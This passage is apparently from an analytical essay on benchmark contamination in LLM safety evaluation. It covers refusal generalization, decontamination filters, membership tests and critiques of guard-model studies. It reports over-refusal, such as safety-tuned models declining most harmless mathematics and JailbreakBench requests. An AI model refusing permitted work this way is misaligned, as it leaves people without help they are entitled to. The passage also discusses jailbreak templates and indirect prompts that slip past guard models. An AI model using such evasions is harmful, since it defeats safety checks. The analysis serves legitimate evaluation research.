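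In the first row, the model "before" safety tuning was apparently the general chat model, which had already trained on Do-Not-Answer, yet it gave unsafe replies to almost a third of the dataset's questions. In one of the report's examples, it wrote email templates for spreading false rumors. Do-Not-Answer samples made up about one in 2,300 training examples at that stage, according to the table. So training on a test prompt doesn't guarantee a memorized refusal, and counting overlapping prompts doesn't measure how many results are inflated.

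Familiarity with a type of attack may have mattered more. The developers also tested harmful requests inside jailbreak templates, using prompts kept out of training. For four attack methods that they describe using in training, the safe-reply rate after tuning was between 86 and 93 percent. For two others, a faked earlier conversation and a request hidden in a programming task, it was 71 and 67 percent. The report implies that all the test attacks use methods from its training section, but that section doesn't list these two. If they were absent from training, the difference suggests that the model learned to recognize particular templates better than attacks in general. The two may also be harder, though before tuning the model did about as well on the faked conversation as on the three lowest-scoring of the four methods used in training, which scored between 48 and 56 percent.

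### Guard models and shared sources

Guard models can also be exposed to benchmark prompts. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to check AI agents' plans before the agents act on them. Some of the training tasks started as prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which GPT-5.4 rewrote as tasks for an agent with tools. The full collection has 5,288 tasks, and the paper doesn't say how many came from each benchmark. The paper tests the guard on two other benchmarks, so its results don't reuse those prompts. But a HarmBench test of this guard would include requests whose aims appeared in its training data.

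In other cases, the training and test sets come from the same project or the same source text. Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models, released WildJailbreak as a safety-training set of 262,000 examples, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores on a WildJailbreak test set. It also reports scores on WildGuard-Test, using a classifier introduced in the same paper as the test as the judge. Even if they have no prompts in common, training and test sets from one project can share a style that makes the test easier.

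*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tries to measure that advantage for methods that detect harmful prompts. Its training set, WildGuardMix, and its test set, WildJailbreak, both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers therefore selected 412 test prompts that shared very little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it. All methods scored 2 to 3 F1 points lower on these prompts, and the researchers conclude that shared style gives a modest advantage. The drop could also be due to difficulty, because the selected prompts use role play, fictional framing and added suffixes. Testing a method trained on unrelated data would help separate the two explanations, since shared style would be unlikely to explain the drop if that method lost the same 2 to 3 points.

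### How filters look for overlap

Decontamination means comparing training texts with test prompts and removing those that are too similar. Suppose a test contains the harmless prompt "Explain how to remove a coffee stain from a white cotton shirt", and the training data contains one of these texts:

| Training text | Exact match | Longest shared word sequence | Word pairs of the test prompt found |
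|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to remove a coffee stain from a white cotton shirt | Yes | 12 words | 11 of 11 |
| Explain how to remove a fresh coffee stain from a white cotton shirt | No | 7 words | 10 of 11 |
| What gets coffee out of white cotton clothes? | No | 2 words | 1 of 11 |

An exact-match filter finds only the first text. Filters that search for shared word sequences (n-grams) can still match a long document when other parts of it have changed, but they work badly on short prompts. Here, one added word is enough to get past a filter that requires eight matching words in a row. A filter that requires thirteen would miss even the identical copy, because the prompt has only twelve words. Many red-teaming prompts are about this short. *LLM360 K2* reports an average length of 14.5 for its Do-Not-Answer questions but doesn't specify whether this is in words or tokens (the word fragments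 that models process).

Text-similarity scores tolerate more changes in wording. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses ROUGE-2 recall, the share of one text's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the other. In the table, the second text, which adds a word, scores 91 percent, and the third, a paraphrase, scores 9 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would therefore catch only the second. The paper's cutoff for a low-overlap prompt was 7 percent, so even the paraphrase would not have qualified.

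Catching paraphrases in general requires embeddings, lists of numbers like those that the SALAD-Bench team used to remove duplicates. For two texts with embeddings u and v, the filter computes the cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Texts with similar meanings tend to score high even if they have few words in common. The choice of threshold is a compromise, though. A low one catches looser paraphrases but may also delete different requests on the same subject, such as how to clean coffee off a carpet. The K2 Chat developers used a threshold of 0.9 and removed 19,391 entries from their safety data. They compared the training entries only with each other, so this step removed repetition and left any overlap with the tests in place.

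Searching by meaning also takes a lot of compute on large datasets. When Spiesberger and colleagues looked for duplicates in Olmo 3's data, they searched all of the fine-tuning data, including 2 million instruction examples, but only 1 percent of the pretraining data. If a prompt appeared in ten pretraining documents, a random sample of that size would have about a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them. A full search is practical for safety tuning, which uses far less text and is where models learn most of their refusals. Every filter described here would probably still miss a Morse-code version of an AdvBench question, like those in K2-V2's training data, unless the developer decoded it first.

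Sun and colleagues compared their training data with two agent benchmarks and found no shared sequences of ten or thirteen words. They conclude that their results "reflect generalization rather than memorization". The check makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but it doesn't prove their conclusion, because a language model had rewritten the training tasks and few long sequences from any source would have survived.

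### What outsiders can infer from secret data

Most models have no published training set to search. *K2-V2* notes that developers of open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek usually publish the weights and architecture but not the data sources. Outsiders can instead try a membership test, which looks for signs in a model's behavior that it was trained on a particular text.

One such test, Min-K% Prob, relies on a text's least likely words. A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. In the sentence "Boil the pasta in salted champagne", the last word would surprise most models, but perhaps not one that had trained on this sentence. The test takes the K percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities, a set E, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

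score = (1 / |E|) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens), summed over E.

An unusually high score suggests that the model has seen the text. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, ran the test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with K set to 5, 10 and 20. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning on some ordinary instructions damages the model's refusals because the model had already seen those instructions. The test gave low probabilities that it had, and they consider this explanation ruled out. They did not test red-teaming prompts, so the result does not show whether Llama 2 had seen AdvBench.

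The method would be weak evidence for such prompts anyway. For a 15-token prompt, the score depends on three tokens when K is 20 and on only one when K is 5. Red-teaming prompts also tend to use stock phrases, which a model can predict without having seen the prompt, so the test can flag prompts that weren't in the training data. It is just as likely to miss prompts that were, because safety tuning often trains a model only on the reply. Sun and colleagues exclude the prompt from the training objective, and only about 10 billion of the 17.4 billion tokens in K2-V2's fine-tuning data count toward the objective. A model can therefore learn to refuse a prompt without getting better at predicting its words, and Min-K% would miss this exposure, which matters most here. The test also needs the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, which providers of hosted models generally don't reveal.

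Another approach is to see whether a model can complete a test item from memory. The K2-V2 developers gave models the opening sentences of problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and counted how often they produced the next sentence exactly:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| K2-V2 | 23.3 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 42.0 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 37.8 | 14.5 |

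The Qwen and Llama models came out in 2024, before the 2025 contest, yet Qwen completed 23 percent of its sentences and Llama 10 percent. *K2-V2* explains that most matches for 2025 came from the last sentence of a problem, which usually follows a fixed pattern. A match is therefore poor evidence of exposure when the wording is predictable, as it often is in AdvBench. The drop from one year to the next, 19 points for Qwen, is more informative. The old-new gap is the same kind of comparison for refusals.

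Any membership test should first be tried on a model with known exposure. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) did this for a mathematics contamination test, using two Olmo models that had trained on the problems. Based on accuracy on 700 problems, the test gave 99 percent confidence of contamination for the newer model but only 88 percent for the older one, below the usual 95 percent threshold. Two of the test's other measures did detect the older model's exposure. K2-V2 could be used in the same way to check a test for memorized refusals, once someone has established which prompts are in its data.

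Developers of closed models disclose even less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full safety-tuning data of their current models, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer or HarmBench. Anthropic's early models are known to have been exposed to the company's own red-teaming data. For other models, test results offer only a hint. Li, Han and colleagues found that models from the same organization tend to do well and badly on the same safety tests, and they suggest that training data may matter more than other factors. However, shared usage policies and training methods could produce the same pattern.

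Another argument for keeping the data private is security. Hsiung and colleagues found that refusals broke down more easily when later fine-tuning data resembled the original safety data, with harmfulness scores up to 10 points higher than for dissimilar data. They recommend keeping the safety data confidential because an attacker who knows it could choose similar examples. A developer who does this could still report how many prompts from each public benchmark the data contains, and which filter produced the count.

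## What happens when models are deliberately trained on such prompts

Outsiders can't inspect secret training data, but researchers can expose a model to test items and see what changes. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) did this to check a benchmark of medical advice. NOHARM contains 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, plus ten variants of each case with changes that should not affect the advice. The tested model writes a plan for the patient, and a grading model compares the plan with a list of possible actions that specialists have rated for benefit and harm. In June 2026 the researchers published 30 percent of the benchmark and kept the rest private.

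They then built two systems to exploit the public cases. For one, they put the public cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash and told it to use them where relevant. For the other, they fine-tuned MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small open-weight medical model, on 330 examples. Both systems scored nearly perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones, which neither had seen. The paper shows the exact scores only in a chart.

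The exposure was heavy. The 330 examples are 30 percent of the benchmark's 1,100 items, so they presumably cover 30 patients in 11 versions each. Over four passes through the data, each patient would have appeared 44 times. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. They set the scaling factor, which controls how strongly the addition counts, to 20. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a study of safety tuning that used LoRA matrices of the same rank, set it to 2. A model trained on only a few stray copies of the cases would probably show a much smaller gap.

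Wu and colleagues conclude that overfitting to the public cases is easy to detect, and they found no sign of it in the models they evaluated. But they tested those models through the providers' interfaces in May and June 2026, and the cases were published in mid-June, so few if any of the models can have trained on them. They also report a correlation of 0.95 between public and private scores, but it would be the same if every model had gained ten points on the public cases.

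The experiment shows the effect of memorization when every item needs its own answer. NOHARM's specialists rated about 42 possible actions per case, and knowing the right plan for one patient is little help with the next. Refusals are different, because nearly the same reply is correct for every harmful prompt. A model that learns to decline a request about forging banknotes has also learned the right reply to one about forging passports. Training on public prompts could therefore raise refusal rates on private ones too, but the model would also wrongly refuse some harmless requests.

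### Small safety-tuning sets and unseen harmful prompts

The best evidence that refusals generalize comes from studies that train on a few hundred harmful prompts and test on other datasets. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the same effect in Meta's chat model, which generalized from examples of safe replies so early that the developers collected only a few thousand before switching to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

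*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how few safety examples were enough. The researchers randomly selected 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into commands and write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these examples with 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on the result. The harmful test prompts included 100 malicious instructions drafted by GPT-3, 178 requests for hateful text, 40 prompts on controversial topics and 100 that recommended physically dangerous acts. Another 100 came from a related Anthropic dataset, so those were less independent of the training data.

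When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe replies to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with as few as 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The researchers measured harmfulness mainly with a scoring model on a scale from 0 to 4, so their results can't be converted into refusal rates. With 2,000 examples, the model was also too cautious in answering more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

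Safety training generalized less well across grammatical forms. Bianchi and colleagues trained one model on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") and another on the same requests written as commands ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The model trained on questions complied with malicious commands more often than the one trained on commands, although it had seen requests with the same aims. An even mix of the two forms worked about as well as commands alone. A model could therefore respond differently to old and new prompts simply because its safety-tuning data contained mostly one grammatical form and the new prompts use the other.

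Later studies used the same basic method. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) combines 200 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data with 1,800 ordinary instructions. Testing such a model on SALAD-Bench could therefore mean testing it partly on its own training prompts. Xue and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing training data that did not overlap with their test sets. They used what appear to be about 250 harmful requests with refusals, along with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. Before this training, a Llama 3 model modified to remove its safeguards complied with 86 percent of requests in SORRY-Bench, 80 percent of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 85 percent of those in HEx-PHI. Afterward, it complied with 1.4 percent in SORRY-Bench and 0 percent in the other two.

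Taken alone, those figures look like almost perfect generalization to unseen prompts. But the researchers also tested the models on harmless requests, including school mathematics problems. They later replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests that they had made by removing the harmful part from the training prompts. The table gives refusal rates in percent, as measured by a search for refusal phrases:

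| Model and harmless training data | JailbreakBench, harmful | JailbreakBench, harmless | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before tuning | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 3, ordinary instructions | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3, matched harmless requests | 97 | 56 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5, before tuning | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, ordinary instructions | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5, matched harmless requests | 99 | 75 | 0 |

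A Llama model refused every unseen harmful prompt, but it also declined 96 percent of mathematics problems, so its perfect score comes from refusing almost everything, not from recognizing harm. The versions trained on matched harmless requests give better evidence of learning to recognize harm, because they answered the mathematics problems and still declined at least 97 percent of the harmful requests. Even so, they refused more than half of JailbreakBench's harmless requests, which cover topics similar to the harmful ones. Apparently, much of what they learned was to refuse certain topics or wording.

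*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports a less extreme trade-off. After safety tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resisted more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model resisted more than 75 percent. Rejection rates on harmless prompts that sounded toxic rose above 20 percent. The smaller Qwen model began refusing such prompts early in fine-tuning.

The choice of starting model also affects what these experiments can show. The Llama 3 and Qwen models in the table are chat models with their safeguards removed, so a few hundred examples may have restored refusals that the original developers had taught them. Training could then seem to generalize when it only reactivated earlier safety tuning. *FalseReject* (2025), which introduces training data to reduce excessive refusal, uses base models for this reason. Bianchi and colleagues also started from base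 models, so reactivation can't explain why their models became safer.

### What harmful prompts have in common inside a model

Refusals could spread this easily because a model represents many harmful prompts in a similar way. As a model reads a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in the space of these numbers that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. If r is such a direction with length 1 and h is the activation, they can remove that component by computing

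h′ = h − (h · r) r.

If removing a direction makes the model answer prompts that it used to refuse, the refusals depended on that direction. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* describes an earlier method that removes one "false-refusal direction" so that the model answers harmless prompts again.

If one direction controls most refusals, the model should refuse any prompt that pushes its activation far enough along that direction, whether or not it has seen the prompt before. D, the extra old-new gap of an exposed model, should then be close to zero. This prediction fails for harmful requests that the model doesn't represent as harmful, perhaps because they use plain words or describe an unfamiliar kind of harm.

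Xue and colleagues also found that refusals were related to how similar a request was to the training data. They tuned Llama 2 on harmful requests only, then gave it harmless requests from the Koala test set. They compared the model's activations on each request with its activations on the harmless remainders of the training prompts. The requests it refused were closer to the remainders than the requests it answered. This correlation, in a model that refused almost every remainder, can't show that the similarity caused the refusals. But it is consistent with their finding that refusals became rarer as they reworded the remainders more heavily.

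*Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the spread of refusals by the similarity between harmful prompts. In a simple version of that argument, f(v) is the logarithm of the probability that the model refuses prompt v. A small training step on a refusal to prompt u changes the weights in the direction that raises f(u) fastest. To a first approximation it changes f(v) by

Δf(v) ≈ η K(u, v), where K(u, v) = ∇f(u) · ∇f(v).

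Here η is the step size, and K is large if the same weight changes make the model more likely to refuse both prompts. K tends to be high between harmful prompts, so training the model to refuse some of them makes it more likely to refuse the rest. If K is also high between harmful and harmless prompts, the model starts to refuse the harmless ones too.

The formula also suggests how much exposure to one exact prompt should matter. Suppose a developer trains on n harmful prompts, and K is 1 for a prompt with itself and c for any two different harmful prompts. One training pass pushes a training prompt toward refusal by 1 + (n − 1)c units and an unseen harmful prompt by nc units. With n = 10 and c = 0.1, the training prompt gets 1.9 units and the unseen one 1.0. With n = 250, the figures are 25.9 and 25, a difference of less than 4 percent, because in a large safety-tuning set nearly all of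 the push comes from the other prompts.

A fresh prompt in an unfamiliar style would have a lower c. If c were 0.05, the prompt would get only 12.5 units, about half as much as the training prompts. A large gap between old and new prompts could therefore appear even if no refusal depended on an exact prompt, because the fresh prompts would be further from the training set as a whole. These numbers are invented, and K changes during training, so the calculation can't predict the size of a real gap.

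*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* takes the harmful samples for its activation analysis from AdvBench, HEx-PHI and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which are public and full of explicit requests. A model may represent these prompts similarly because they ask for harm, because they share a blunt style, or because it was trained to refuse them. A direction found with such prompts needs testing on plainly worded harmful requests from outside the public sets before it is treated as a representation of harm.

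### Repetition, model size and later training

Experiments on capability benchmarks have varied exposure more systematically. Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy*, fine-tuned five models on general instructions mixed with half of a benchmark. They used four benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science questions, common misconceptions and general knowledge. The comparison models trained on the same general data without the benchmark items. Averaged over the five models, accuracy rose by these numbers of percentage points:

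| Training items | Trained half | Other half | Difference (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one copy | 22.2 | 11.5 | 10.7 |
| Original wording, five copies | 35.7 | 9.4 | 26.3 |
| Reworded, one copy | 9.6 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Reworded, five copies | 12.9 | 6.9 | 6.0 |

Repeating the original items increased the gain on the trained half but not on the other half, so the number of copies may matter more to D than whether an item appears in the training data at all. Rewording the items reduced the gain on both halves, but much more on the trained half, so most of the remaining gain also appeared on items the models had not seen. If refusals behave similarly, a developer who trains on loose paraphrases of AdvBench would raise refusal rates on AdvBench and on similar new prompts by nearly the same amount, and comparing the two would show almost no sign of that training.

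Exposure during pretraining seems to work differently. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set of 5,000 competition problems. The models had to write out their solutions. With up to 10 copies, their scores stayed near those of uncontaminated models. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to nearly the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of the training text, far more than accidental contamination would normally add.

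In a check with up to 316 copies, the gains disappeared when the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers of a problem. In both cases, accuracy fell to 0.04 percent or less, as low as without contamination. Memorized refusals should fail in the same way on heavily reworded prompts. However, models this small can barely solve competition problems, so they had little general ability to rely on. The larger models that Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned did improve on unseen items.

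Even a single copy made almost all the models predict the reference solutions better than the researchers estimated unlimited training on clean data would allow, but it barely changed the scores for correct answers. A membership test like Min-K%, which measures how well a model predicts a text, could therefore detect exposure that has no practical effect on the benchmark score.

Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. Across model sizes, further training on fresh text weakened the effect and made the contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions. The number of copies at which extra training began to hurt these predictions fell from 32 for the smallest model to one for a model with 93 million parameters. The researchers tested only models much smaller than current chat models, so the threshold of 100 copies and these crossover points should not be applied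 directly to chat models.

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems improved predictions of the test solutions in models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of them and worsened predictions in models trained on more. On altered problems that were new to every model, fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models apparently learned something general while forgetting the memorized solutions, and for models of this size the forgetting had the larger effect.

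Safety tuning differs from this setting in ways that could make memorization stronger or weaker. It comes late in training, so less new text follows to dilute it. Refusals are also short, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that randomness in word choice disrupts short memorized answers less. When they raised the sampling temperature from 0 to 1, the accuracy of the largest model after 316 copies fell by about 45 percent on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100 percent on solutions of about 400. A memorized one-sentence refusal would probably survive such randomness, so raising the temperature is a poor way to expose it. Refusals to different prompts are so similar that later safety tuning on new prompts would tend to reinforce an old refusal, whereas new mathematics problems don't repeat an old solution.

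### Training on AdvBench or Do-Not-Answer

None of the experiments above trains a model on AdvBench or Do-Not-Answer and then tests it on fresh prompts in the same harm categories. The closest cases are *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, which trains on AdvBench requests but tests on HarmBench, and the K2 Chat comparison, whose "before" model had apparently already been trained on Do-Not-Answer.

An inexpensive experiment could estimate how much training on an exact prompt changes the rate at which a model refuses it. A researcher could randomly split the 939 Do-Not-Answer questions in half within each of the twelve types of harm, then fine-tune one copy of a base model on refusals to the first half and another copy on refusals to the second. Both fine-tuning sets would include the same ordinary instructions, and both copies would answer all 939 questions. Each question would be familiar to one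 copy and new to the other, so differences in difficulty, topic and phrasing would largely cancel out when the researcher compared refusal rates on familiar and new questions. If the copies disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the margin of error would be about ±3 percentage points.

The training mixture would need harmless requests on the same topics, as in Xue and colleagues' second version. Otherwise both copies of the model might refuse nearly everything, and the difference would be zero whatever they had memorized. Repeating the experiment with each question included once and then five times would show whether repetition matters as much for refusals as it does for test answers. A third copy of the model, tuned on no harmful prompts, would show how far the refusals had spread beyond the questions each copy had seen. Both halves of Do-Not-Answer share GPT-4's style, so testing whether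 the refusals extend beyond it would require newly written prompts in other styles.

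## Public prompts compared with new prompts in a different style

Two studies tried to detect whether models already in use had been trained on public red-teaming prompts. Each compared a model's results on public prompts with its results on new prompts written for the study, found a large gap, and suggested that training on the public prompts might explain it. But the new prompts were also less direct, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the prompts' style from the effect of their age.

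### Young's test of ten guard models

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and others on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. A guard scored a point for blocking a harmful prompt or passing a harmless one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Young reads this drop as a sign of overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly through training on them. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, which Young considers the best generalization in the group.

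The paper's table of sources lists a total of 1,445 prompts, but its rows add up to 1,545. The discrepancy is in the harmless prompts, which add up to 610 rather than the listed total of 510. Nearly all the accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts, so about 100 of the listed harmless prompts were probably never used.

A bigger problem is that a much larger share of the public prompts are harmless. Young describes the public part as JailbreakBench plus two collections of jailbreak prompts, one of them gathered from the internet by a group called TrustAIRLab. Those sources have at most 900 prompts between them, so the rest must come from OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations that Young included as harmless examples. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are therefore harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. This difference alone can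 create a gap in accuracy. A guard that let everything through would be right on 38 percent of the public prompts and 7 percent of the new ones, a drop of 32 points.

Young also reports each guard's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is enough to work out the gap on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 767 of the 935 harmful prompts and classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. If it was right about all ten harmless new prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 harmful new ones (29 percent) and 728 of the 800 harmful public ones (91 percent). If it was wrong about all ten, the rates are 36 and 90 percent. The same calculation for the nine guards in Young's comparison gives these approximate gaps, in percentage points:

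| Guard model | Published gap | Gap on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |

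LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap between public and new prompts disappears when only harmful prompts are compared. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful public prompts and a similar share of the new ones. Its public score was high because it passed harmless conversations. Qwen3Guard's gap remains in the same comparison.

I would not call Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B a good generalizer, though.

It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets and misclassified about a third of the harmless ones. In 11 percent of its replies, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it. A guard that guessed at random would also show no gap between the two sets. WildGuard and the larger Granite model are better comparisons for Qwen3Guard because both caught more than 80 percent of the harmful public prompts. Their detection rates also fell by 30 points or more on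 the new prompts. Qwen3Guard's gap is roughly 14 to 22 points larger than theirs, and that difference is a fairer measure of what is peculiar to Qwen3Guard than the published 57-point gap.

### What made Young's new prompts hard

Young wrote the new prompts to sound like ordinary professional or personal requests, set in research, business or customer service. Young describes the public prompts as explicitly harmful and easy to match to a pattern. A guard that only reacts to alarming words would show the same gap, so the result supports cue-based classification at least as well as it supports memorization.

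Some of the new prompts may not be harmful. In one, a customer asks for a refund after the return period because of a death in the family. Another is an ordinary household-safety question. Both come from categories in which Young counted letting the prompt through as a failure, and the guards' error rates in those categories were 84 and 89 percent. The paper reports a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement), which shows that the annotators applied the labels consistently. But a guard built to catch violence and crime should not be expected to block a refund request.

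Old jailbreaks were also hard for the guards, so being public is not enough to make a prompt easy. The guards' average error rate was 57 percent on the TrustAIRLab prompts and 55 percent on the other jailbreak collection, compared with 9 to 28 percent on the JailbreakBench categories. The TrustAIRLab prompts date from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to train on them, yet most guards still missed many.

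Qwen3Guard is an exception. Even if it caught every harmful JailbreakBench prompt, it must also have caught at least 88 percent of the 700 jailbreaks. Exposure to these jailbreaks could explain that, but the guard could also have learned what jailbreaks usually look like from broad training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training samples, some labeled by people and some synthetic, with prompts generated to cover every category of the developers' safety policy.

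Young also tried seven instruction templates around the test prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young takes as a sign of "true semantic understanding". The templates changed only the instructions to the guard, not the test prompts, so the result is little evidence for or against memorization, although Young's interpretation seems to conflict with the claim of overfitting.

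Young is more careful in the paper's limitations section than in its abstract, writing that contamination "cannot be definitively proven" and that the gap could reflect a change in the kind of prompt, overfitting to a style, or real differences in ability. Young also warns that the new prompts may favor attack styles Young expected to succeed, and gives a margin of error of about 8 points for them. That margin is far too small to account for Qwen3Guard's gap, but the cause of the gap is still unknown.

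### A detector that fell from a perfect score to zero

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop. The paper introduces a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injection (inserting instructions that make a model abandon its assigned task). For comparison, the researchers tested protectai-v2, an existing detector with 184 million parameters. Its F1 score was 1.000 on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model and 0.000 on the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench. They call this evidence of memorization.

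The two tests measured different tasks. The 50 prompts were a mixture of harmless requests, injections and jailbreaks, while JailbreakBench's 200 prompts are 100 plain harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, all without attack text. The detector protectai-v2 flagged almost nothing in either half. It is designed to detect inserted instructions, and a plain request for a defamatory article contains none, so it could fail this test completely without having memorized any prompts.

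The zero is also odd as a number. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, with recall R, the share of harmful prompts that are flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Neves and colleagues say they report the best F1 over all decision thresholds. But at the lowest threshold a detector flags everything, which on a set that is half harmful gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. A full search would return at least that, so the F1 of zero must come from a fixed threshold or a search that stopped too early. The same table also reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For protectai-v2 it was 0.600, where guessing would give 0.5, so the detector was poor at this task but better than guessing.

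The perfect score is just as hard to interpret. A language model generated the 50 new prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have reproduced publicly known attacks. They describe the set as a feasibility probe, too small to support claims of statistical significance. Their "unseen" set, JailbreakBench, has been public since 2024, and Young counts it as public. The same prompts were the old, easy set in Young's study and the new, impossible set in theirs, mainly because the detectors were built for different jobs.

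Neves and colleagues added TrustAIRLab's jailbreaks and Anthropic's red-teaming data to the training data for one version of their detector. So some guard developers do train on the kind of public prompts that Young used for testing, though nobody outside Alibaba can say whether Qwen3Guard's developers did.

### Wedd's comparison of AdvBench with private scenarios

Wedd makes a stronger claim about chat models in *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*. The paper comes from Failure-First, a small independent project that publishes its work on its own website and uses it to promote commercial services. The project's *Research Papers* page lists the paper as a final draft. Failure-First ran some of its AdvBench tests through free access to hosted models, and rate limits cut several of them short.

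Wedd compared the first 60 prompts of AdvBench with 60 scenarios written in March 2026 and kept in a private repository. The scenarios, in six groups of ten, all involve robots or other physical systems and are longer and less direct than AdvBench's one-line commands. Wedd used a keyword search for refusal phrases to judge whether each model had complied. The paper gives two different results for Arcee's Trinity Large Preview, and the table includes both. The odds ratio is the odds of compliance on the new scenarios divided by the odds on AdvBench.

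| Model | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, new scenarios | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 of 59 (15.3%) | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 83.1 | 328 |
| Nemotron-3-nano-30B | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 33.3 | 4.3 |
| Trinity, first figure | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 52 of 59 (88.1%) | 51.5 | 12.8 |
| Trinity, second figure | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 56.7% of 60 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

Wedd accepts that the new scenarios are harder to refuse and uses the 33-point gap of Nvidia's Nemotron model as an estimate of that effect. Qwen3-8B's gap is 50 points larger, and Wedd attributes the excess to training on AdvBench or datasets derived from it. Wedd concludes that Qwen3-8B has memorized the look of AdvBench prompts rather than learned to recognize harm.

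This is the D comparison, with Nemotron as the unexposed model. The result holds on both scales, with D at 50 points and the ratio between the two odds ratios at about 76. It is also unlikely to be due to chance. If every reply is treated as independent, the margin of error on D is about ±23 points, and the ratio of odds ratios could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to about 760. The figure of 328 is much less certain, since one more refusal of a new scenario would have cut it to 161. The true uncertainty is larger than these margins because the scenarios within each group of ten resemble one another.

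### Was Nemotron a suitable comparison model?

Nemotron probably trained on some AdvBench prompts too. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Technical Report* lists the RedTeam-2K dataset among the sources of unsafe prompts for the model's safety tuning. Luo, Liu and colleagues (*JailBreakV*, 2024) built that dataset of 2,000 harmful requests partly from AdvBench, selecting and sometimes revising the prompts by hand. They don't say in the text how many came from AdvBench, and the ones that did may not include any of Wedd's first 60.

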